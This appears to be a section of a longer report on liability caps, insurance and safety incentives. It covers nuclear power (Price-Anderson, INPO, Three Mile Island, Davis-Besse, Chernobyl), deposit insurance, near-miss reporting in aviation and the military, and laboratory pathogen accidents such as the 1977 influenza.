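In the 1950s, the threat of enormous claims deterred American companies from building reactors. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some money for victims and limits what the industry must pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the present arrangement:

- **Insurance.** Each large plant must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that private insurers offer.
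- **Retrospective charges.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally. They pay up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge, which makes $165.9 million.
- **The cap.** With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate victims further.

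In return, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims do not have to prove fault. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to cover new reactors licensed by the end of 2065.

No American accident has yet exhausted the insurance, but a severe one could reach the cap. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because it would involve three reactors. Victims might also wait years for their money, since no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year.

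The worked example overstated the owner's legal incentive to install the safeguard. The $16.3 billion comes from the whole industry and its insurers, and the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same charge as everyone else. Halving the chance of the accident would therefore save that owner only about $830 a year in expected charges. The owner would also be less likely to lose the reactor, which would add $25,000 a year to the safeguard's value if the reactor were worth $5 billion and uninsured. The total is still far below the safeguard's cost of $300,000.

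Owners of very small reactors face even less of the cost. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the shared pool, and their owners need at most $74 million of insurance. The government pays for damage above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million. A lower limit is partly reasonable because a small reactor holds less radioactive material, but one plant can have several of them.

### Equal charges and risk-based charges

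How the industry divides the bill may matter more for safety than the size of the bill. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) models an owner's decision about when to install new safety equipment. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required better control-room displays and emergency procedures but set no common deadline. Owners who waited could expect to pay less, because the equipment would become cheaper as others installed it, but they ran a higher risk of an accident in the meantime.

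The economists assumed that a reactor had a 0.03 per cent chance of an accident each year and that the equipment would cut this by a tenth. They then calculated how long a profit-seeking owner would wait.

| Maximum charge per reactor | Wait if all owners pay the same | Wait if owners with the equipment pay 30 per cent less |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.8 years | 3.6 years |
| $65 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
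| $105 million | 3.4 years | 0.5 years |

Raising an equal charge from $5 million to $105 million brings the installation forward by less than five months. Adding the discount at the higher charge brings it forward by almost three years.

If all owners pay the same charge, the equipment saves money only by preventing an accident at the owner's own reactor. It lowers the chance of one by 3 in 100,000 a year, which is worth roughly $3,000 a year when the charge is $105 million. With the discount, the owner also saves $31.5 million whenever any reactor in the country has an accident. If there are 100 reactors, the chance of that is about 3 per cent a year, so the discount is worth nearly $1 million a year.

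These results come from a model and depend on assumptions such as owners being unable to pass the charge on to customers. In related work, Dubin and Rothwell found that plants with more failures and operator errors installed the new displays sooner. That supports the model's prediction that owners act faster when they face a higher risk, but it doesn't test the discount. The charges are still equal today. Risk-based charges would require a rating of each reactor's risk that owners, and probably courts, would accept.

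Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy, because owners do not have to insure against the whole risk. Heyes agrees but thinks nobody knows how large the subsidy is. Dubin and Rothwell estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year, and Heyes's own correction cut that about tenfold. He trusts neither figure, because both depend on a chance of catastrophe inferred from premiums for much smaller losses. In the 1980s those premiums implied a chance of a serious release at least thirty times higher than the NRC's estimate, so either the insurance was very expensive to administer or the insurers were far more pessimistic than the regulator.

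### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The operators believed from misleading instrument readings that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though very little radiation escaped.

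Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The owner, General Public Utilities, faced a clean-up bill of about $1 billion, had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity, and could not restart the undamaged reactor next door until October 1985. The liability cap did not help the company, because most of its losses were on its own site.

The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry described earlier, blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It concluded that complying with regulations was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The Government Accountability Office (GAO) quotes this recommendation in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

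Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. They had a strong common interest in each other's safety, because an accident at one carelessly run plant could turn the public against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also ordered expensive changes at every reactor after Three Mile Island, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong.

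Price-Anderson now also gives reactor owners a financial reason to police one another. If all 94 operating reactors are equally risky, a company that owns one is 93 times as likely to pay a charge for someone else's accident as for its own. This probably mattered little in 1979, when the charge was only $5 million per reactor. Shared blame and the prospect of new regulation were much more important.

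### How the institute works

Every company with a licence to build or run an American nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Chief executives of member companies sit on its board, and member dues fund most of its roughly $110 million budget. INPO explains its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

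The system relies mainly on inspection by peers. A team of 18 to 25 specialists, many of them borrowed from other companies, visits a plant and watches people work. It tests control-room crews on simulated emergencies and examines maintenance, training and leadership. Smaller teams visit between these reviews, so each plant gets a visit about every two years. The visitors compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the NRC's rules. They can recognise a shortcut that an outsider would miss, because they do the same jobs at their own plants.

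INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. In INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), 1 is excellent and 5 means a substantially reduced margin of safety. The team tells the company's chief executive the result in private, so a poor rating reaches the top of a large electricity company even if an engineer's complaint about maintenance never does. The ratings grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives, who wanted to know how their plants compared with others.

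If a company does not respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and ultimately suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make insurance harder to obtain, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the industry owns. NEIL is the only provider of the $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance that the NRC requires, and poor evaluations can raise a member's premiums. This is close to the risk-based charge that Dubin and Rothwell recommended, except that NEIL's premiums are for insurance against damage to the plant. GAO found in 1991 that the companies selling liability insurance did not receive the reports.

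Neither does the public. INPO argues that workers speak frankly only if their words stay private, and that companies facing publicity would defend themselves instead of looking for weaknesses. This is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the ratings are honest. An association that depends on its members' dues could become lenient without anyone outside the industry noticing.

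The NRC provides the legal force that INPO lacks. Its inspectors can read INPO's reports at the plants, and INPO must make sure that a company reports any violation of federal rules. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how a private rating can be more persuasive when executives know that a public body can close the plant. INPO had criticised its management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's leadership was at fault, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

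Self-policing can also displace public oversight. In 1982 the NRC cut its special management inspections from ten the previous year to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. GAO also counted about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the warnings reached the plants but not the public.

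### Who deserves credit for fewer shutdowns

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 most went a full year without an automatic shutdown, according to INPO. Reactors also produced 91 per cent of their maximum possible output, up from 63 per cent. Shutdowns rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, but from a record low.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit. It spread lessons between companies that had worked largely alone, and it gave chief executives a reason to care about them. But every operator joined, so there is no comparison group of American plants without peer inspection. The NRC was also tightening its training and equipment requirements at the time. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s and had faults that engineers later fixed, and several poor performers closed in the 1990s. Owners also had a commercial reason to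 improve, since a shut-down reactor earns nothing.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have rapidly lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, a meltdown would have been likely. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery was about 6 in 1,000, at least 60 times the usual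 calculated rate.

The NRC had plenty of warning. Its resident inspector had seen pictures of rust and boric acid on the lid in 2000, and acid deposits had clogged the plant's air monitors. The inspectors did not recognise what these signs meant and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them. The agency also considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

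In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date in mid-February. GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate for this decision was too low, yet still above the level the agency normally accepts. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost the owner, a finding the agency's chairman sharply criticised, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

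INPO did not prevent the damage either. Its teams visited every plant about every two years, so at least one visit probably took place while the hole was growing. Its reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its inspectors misjudged the deposits or never saw them. An NRC task force blamed the NRC itself, the plant's owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. INPO later called the event a defining moment and told all plants to study it and investigate any condition they could not readily explain.

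The two overseers were less independent than they looked because both relied heavily on the owner's records and explanations. Everyone could therefore end up with the same mistaken belief that the acid came from a harmless source.

Davis-Besse also shows that the prospect of a financial loss only motivates managers who believe it could happen. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, but repairs and two years of lost production cost the company roughly $600 million. Finding the leak early through a thorough cleaning and inspection would have cost far less.

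### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Regulated companies, which could usually recover their costs from customers, sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers, which kept any profit and bore any loss. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

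*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that were not. The measures included unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' radiation doses. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity. Hausman argues that the new owners had a financial reason to maintain their plants well, because accidents and faults cause shutdowns, which cost a competitive producer a great deal in lost sales.

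Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected several problems with data and methods, the improvement was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. An effect that depends on two years is weak evidence that the profit motive makes reactors safer. Still, neither study found evidence that the sales made ordinary safety worse, which was the original fear.

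Hausman cautions that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly, and that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could sometimes make more money by running a faulty reactor than by repairing it. She also warns that the result may not hold for a plant nearing permanent closure, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

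### What unplanned shutdowns reveal about meltdowns

A safety system shuts a reactor down automatically when something has gone wrong. The Three Mile Island accident began with such a shutdown, so having fewer of them removes some chances for disaster. But that accident became a meltdown because a valve stuck and the operators made mistakes, and a count of shutdowns is a poor measure of either problem.

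Many of the faults behind shutdowns are in equipment that makes electricity. INPO traced much of the recent rise in shutdowns to four systems, including turbine generators, main transformers and the supply of water to the steam generators. Reliable transformers are good for business and prevent some stress on the reactor, but they would not have kept acid off the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

Suppose half of a reactor's meltdown risk comes from accidents that begin with ordinary shutdowns, and the other half from accidents that begin with floods, earthquakes and sudden breaks in large pipes or vessels. Cutting shutdowns from six a year to one would then reduce the total risk by at most 42 per cent, if nothing else changed.

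The same incentive can also increase the danger. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns nearly $1 million a day. That revenue gives its owner a good reason to prevent faults, but also a reason to postpone a precautionary shutdown when the evidence of danger is ambiguous. A six-week delay, about what FirstEnergy obtained, would bring such a plant about $40 million in sales.

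Better proxies would include how often owners voluntarily close a plant to investigate a warning, and how long known leaks go unrepaired. Both are hard to interpret. For example, a plant with more voluntary shutdowns may be more careful or may have more faults. But both are more directly related to what went wrong at Davis-Besse.

### Deposit insurance and banking crises

Banking offers a more direct test of what happens when someone else pays, because systemic crises are common enough to count. Deposit insurance could make them less likely by stopping runs, since insured depositors have no reason to hurry to withdraw their money, but it could also make them more likely by creating the moral hazard described at the start.

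Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002). They found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a systemic banking crisis. The link was stronger where the insurance covered more of people's deposits, where the government ran the scheme, and where institutions were weak. The last finding suggests that good supervision can contain much of the moral hazard.

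The outcome here is the catastrophe itself, but reverse causation is again possible, since a government may introduce insurance because its banks are already fragile.

Later work found that the effect depends on timing. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) examined banks before and during the global financial crisis. Generous insurance was associated with riskier banks before the crisis, but with safer banks and more stable banking systems during it. In terms of the cascade model, insurance seems to make initial failures more likely but also to help stop them from spreading. The harm before the crisis was larger than the benefit during it, although data from the crisis alone would have suggested that insurance made banks safer.

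### German savings banks without a state guarantee

Germany's public savings banks provide a natural experiment. Local and state governments had long guaranteed these banks' debts, so lenders had little reason to care what the banks did with the money. In 2001, after a legal challenge under European competition rules, Germany agreed to end the guarantees.

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, compared 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks from 1996 to 2006. The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers after the decision, but the other banks did not. Investors demanded higher interest on the savings banks' bonds as soon as the news came out, and the savings banks moved away from debt whose price depends most on risk.

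The comparison is convincing because the pressure came from a legal dispute rather than a wave of bad loans at the savings banks. It shows that guarantees change behaviour, but it concerns fairly ordinary lending by mostly small banks. Refusing a loan to a weak local business reduces a bank's expected losses but does not necessarily protect it from a national slump.

The larger *Landesbanken*, regional banks owned by state governments and savings banks, reacted very differently to the same agreement, which let them keep issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. Several borrowed heavily before the deadline and put much of the money into foreign securities, including some backed by American mortgages. One of them, SachsenLB, needed a rescue in August 2007, and the authorities broke up another, WestLB, in 2012. The four years' notice gave the banks that posed the greater systemic risk time to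 exploit the guarantee.

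## Near misses, redundancy and learning before disaster

A near miss can reveal a danger without killing anyone, if somebody recognises it, reports it and tells others who run the same equipment. At Davis-Besse, photographs showed the rust two years before anyone understood what it meant. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can learn from near misses well enough to run dangerous technologies safely.

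### Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island and later developed his ideas in a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument has three premises:

- Small failures of equipment, procedures and people will always happen.
- In some systems, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. Perrow called this interactive complexity. It arises when parts share pipes, power supplies or space, or do several jobs at once.
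- In some systems, one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow called this tight coupling.

Perrow concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will occasionally have an accident that no amount of care could have prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be very rare. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetable mistake can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict genetic engineering.

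He also argued that better management could not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need crews who follow a central plan without hesitating.

Perrow's theory would be hard to refute with evidence because he gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling and did not specify an accident rate. A plant that melts down once in a million years fits the theory as well as one that melts down every decade.

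His main example, Three Mile Island, was also more foreseeable than the theory allows. In September 1977, eighteen months before that accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island later did. They were lucky, because the reactor was at low power and they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. In February 1978, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be very serious in other circumstances, and he wanted operators to get clear instructions. The company had still not sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

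### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of two US Navy aircraft carriers. At busy times, jets land about a minute apart on a carrier's moving deck, which is crowded with fuel and weapons. Many of the crew are barely out of their teens, and most leave within a few years.

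The researchers attributed the good records of these "high-reliability organisations" to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. They also offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management. Carrier crews follow rank in routine work, defer to whoever has the most experience when the deck is busy, and switch to rehearsed procedures in an emergency, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Air traffic controllers similarly gather behind a colleague to watch the screen with him when traffic is heavy.

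One story from the carrier *Carl Vinson* shows how a crew can encourage honesty. A sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent all airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the officers commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

The weakness of this research is its choice of cases. The Berkeley group studied organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so it could not show which habits explained their success. Perrow replied that aircraft carriers are less tightly coupled than they look, since a pilot who cannot land can circle, refuel or fly elsewhere.

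Carrier crews also learn from constant practice, and the Navy learned from many accidents. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 39 in 1996, although they also flew less by then. Reactor operators and virologists cannot learn from hundreds of disasters. La Porte and his colleagues never promised that other organisations could copy what they had seen.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

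The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they should have been an easy case for the high-reliability school. The armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and leaders who knew that a single accident could be catastrophic. Sagan searched official records and found a long series of close calls, including these:

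- On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights. The intruder was probably a bear.
- The next day, the Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg base in California, on a schedule it had set before the crisis. It had meanwhile put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base, so Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.
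- In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed about seven miles from Thule, an American base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

The Thule bomber was itself a safeguard. Its crew watched the base's early-warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether Soviet missiles had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion at the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have in a real attack.

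Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He added that people who cause a near miss risk blame and their superiors risk embarrassment, so both have reasons to hide it or describe it as a success. Military secrecy made this easier. An organisation may therefore fail to learn even when its leaders sincerely want it to.

No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but the system that manages the weapons could still be dangerous, just as a reactor can be dangerous without having had an accident. Someone could instead read every near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. La Porte objected that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement between the two schools.

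These events differ in what stopped them. At Thule, the design of the bombs was a deliberate safeguard that worked, whereas at Volk Field nobody had planned for an officer with a car to intervene. A count of near misses that ignores this difference is little help in judging how close the disasters were.

### Redundancy and common causes

Both schools care about redundancy, which means having more than one safeguard for the same danger. Redundancy looks extremely effective in the simplest calculation, which assumes that safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, both fail once in a million times.

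A flood, a fault in a shared cable or a mistake in the maintenance manual can disable both safeguards at once. If such common-cause failures make up 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures, they happen in 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000 demands. Separate failures that coincide add another (0.95/1,000)², or about 1 in 1.1 million. The safeguards therefore fail together about once in 19,600 demands, roughly fifty times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

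The table adds a third safeguard of the same kind and assumes that a common cause disables all of them.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards all fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 |

If the share is 5 per cent, adding a third safeguard reduces the risk by less than 2 per cent, while separating the two existing safeguards well enough to bring the share down to 1 per cent reduces it by almost 80 per cent. Money for safety is therefore often better spent on a wall between two pumps, or on a second pump of a different design, than on a third pump.

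The fire at Browns Ferry in March 1975 is the classic example. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, because supposedly separate circuits ran close together. The operators kept the core cool with other pumps. At Fukushima Daiichi, sea water was the common cause that disabled most of the backup power.

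Extra safeguards can also do harm. In 1966 part of the core melted at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, after a metal plate came loose and blocked the coolant. Engineers had added the plate late in the design as a safety measure. People may also take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, much as each party at Pirbright waited for another to pay for the drains.

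Engineers have to estimate the 5 per cent from events in which several safeguards failed or nearly failed together, because they cannot measure it by testing one pump at a time. Any one plant has few such events, so the estimate depends on plants reporting their near misses to one another.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. A controller had cleared it for the approach while it was still far from the airport, and the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

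The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency, NASA, took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has three features that make people willing to use it and make their reports useful to others:

- It protects reporters. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.
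- The analyst is not the enforcer. NASA cannot punish pilots, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the database.
- The lessons go to everyone. NASA sends alerts to the FAA and others who can fix a hazard, publishes a monthly newsletter, and lets anyone search the database.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. From February 2009 to January 2025, US passenger airlines had no accident that killed more than one passenger. The reporting scheme can explain only part of this record, because engines, training and cockpit warning systems also improved. Its effect is hard to separate from theirs because no comparable country had all the other improvements without the reports.

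A reporting system can find a hazard, but someone with authority still has to remove it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, then counted 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near that airport. On 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. This information existed before the collision, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

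Aviation is also unusually well suited to learning from near misses. Pilots usually die in the crashes they cause, so they want to know about hazards. With tens of thousands of flights a day, even an unusual mistake soon happens again somewhere, often harmlessly. A reactor crew may see a particular fault once in a career, which makes sharing reports between plants even more important.

### Chernobyl

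The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. The reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods, which were meant to slow the reaction, had graphite sections that could briefly speed it up at the bottom of the core as the rods descended from a fully raised position.

Soviet engineers had seen evidence of both problems. In November 1975, a local power surge damaged fuel at an RBMK near Leningrad. The authorities kept the accident secret, and a different ministry ran Chernobyl. In December 1983, engineers starting up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the effect of the rods directly. The reactor's designers wrote to the other plants and said they would make changes. But the plants did not put the necessary precautions in their operating instructions, and control room crews did not know that pressing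 the shutdown button could raise the power.

On the night of the accident, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running a delayed safety test at very low power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

Soviet officials at first blamed the Chernobyl disaster on the operators, who had broken some rules. An international group of nuclear safety experts broadly accepted this account in 1986, but in 1992 it put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to act on what engineers had learned at Ignalina. The group noted a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

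Before Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear industry lacked three safeguards that aviation has. Engineers who publicised a defect risked their careers, the organisation that designed the reactor also analysed its flaw, and nobody had an effective duty to tell the operators about the flaw. Secrecy made this worse, but the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox made a similar mistake in the United States, which had a free press. American nuclear companies later set up a system of peer inspection, partly in response to that mistake.

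Someone understood the essential danger before the accidents at both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This counts against Perrow's strict claim that nobody can foresee such accidents, and supports Sagan's more modest claim that organisations often fail to use what their own staff know.

### What is known about laboratory accidents

Biology has no incident database comparable to aviation's. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, tried to list the publicly known incidents involving the most dangerous pathogens. They found 71 in official reports, news stories, academic papers and documents that campaigners had obtained under freedom-of-information laws. A few were deliberate attacks or accidents in weapons programmes, but most were research accidents in the United States. Manheim and Lewis think so many were American because the United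 States does a lot of research and its records are easy to request.

The list is useful as a minimum. The search was not systematic, and the table has errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium. A review of published medical papers contained only three of the 71 events. A Belgian survey gives a better idea of how much is missing. Only three laboratory infections in Belgium were public knowledge, but laboratory staff who were asked anonymously about 2007 to 2012 reported 74 to 95 more. Of these, 19 to 26 involved more dangerous microbes, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. The public record therefore contained about 3 or 4 per cent of the known infections.

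Several American cases show that laboratories did not learn even from their own accidents. A researcher at the University of New Mexico had an accident with anthrax in 2003, and the same laboratory had another accident the next year. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while cleaning a supposedly foolproof chamber for exposing animals to airborne microbes. The same chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year.

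Warnings also came before some of the worst escapes. In *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) counted 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which led to cases in the community. They examined seven well-documented outbreaks closely and repeatedly found earlier safety concerns or incidents. At a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, for example, workers had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. In April 1979 somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. Anthrax spores drifted over the city and killed at least 66 people.

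This pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that complaints predict outbreaks. Dhawan and colleagues started from famous disasters, and many laboratories where staff complain about filters never have a disaster. The 56 cases out of 70 also do not show how often a leak spreads, because a leak that infects nobody outside the laboratory is much less likely to become known.

### The influenza of 1977

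The most important case on Manheim and Lewis's list is the 1977 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The virus appeared in north-eastern China in May, soon reached the Soviet Union and then spread around the world, infecting millions of people. Influenza viruses normally change every year, but this one was almost identical to strains from about 1950 and had not circulated in people for twenty years. Most older people had some immunity from their youth, so the disease mainly affected people under about 21 and was usually mild.

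A virus cannot circulate for 25 years and hardly change, so someone had probably kept it in a freezer. Manheim and Lewis think it nearly certain that people introduced the virus. They say it could have escaped from a laboratory, come from a live-virus vaccine that was not weakened enough, or been released deliberately.

New genetic evidence favours a vaccine or something similar as the source of the 1977 virus. A study in the journal *Cell* in March 2026 compared the mutations that several viruses, including the one behind COVID-19, had acquired before they caused outbreaks. Only the 1977 virus showed the pattern seen in viruses grown in laboratories or weakened for vaccines, according to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the New York Times that the result points to a failed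 attempt at a weakened vaccine (Zimmer, 2026). James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, cautioned that scientists' samples capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution.

The timing also fits an unnatural origin. In early 1976 an H1N1 swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the United States began a national vaccination programme. In *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, Burke and Schleunes (2024) regard these events as the start of the most plausible path to the 1977 pandemic, in which fear of an H1N1 pandemic led vaccine makers elsewhere to revive an old H1N1 strain. In *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, Kalyar (2024) scored the evidence with a standard checklist and also found an unnatural origin very probable, though not certain.

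*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because they might spread. They were responding to reports that several groups were planning such vaccines. Their warning concerned the new swine strain, but the old human strain posed the same danger.

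How to prevent such an outbreak depends on whether the virus escaped from a freezer or from a trial. Better gloves and filters might have stopped a laboratory escape. If doctors gave the virus to volunteers on purpose, only not holding the trial, or testing the vaccine better beforehand, would have helped. The case is therefore stronger evidence for requiring advance approval than for stricter containment.

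The world was slow to learn from the 1977 influenza pandemic, which may have started in a laboratory. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Dhawan and colleagues report that Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War. A laboratory origin became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010. In 2004 and 2005, a company that supplied test samples sent thousands of laboratories the influenza virus behind the 1957 pandemic instead of a harmless strain. The pandemic virus had not circulated since 1968, so younger people had no immunity. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and nobody is known to have caught it.

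### Microbes that were supposed to be dead

Researchers often kill microbes to study them safely or use them in vaccines. Attempts to kill them sometimes fail, and these failures have continued for most of a century.

In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine containing live virus. The vaccine severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten, including those who caught polio from vaccinated children. Swedish researchers had already shown that the method for killing the virus was unreliable. Vaccine from another company, Wyeth, was linked to 37 cases, but the report on it stayed confidential. In Latin America, badly inactivated veterinary vaccines repeatedly caused outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a brain infection of horses and people, until the early 1970s. Many investigators think a laboratory sample containing live virus also started the 1995 epidemic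 in Venezuela and Colombia, which infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300.

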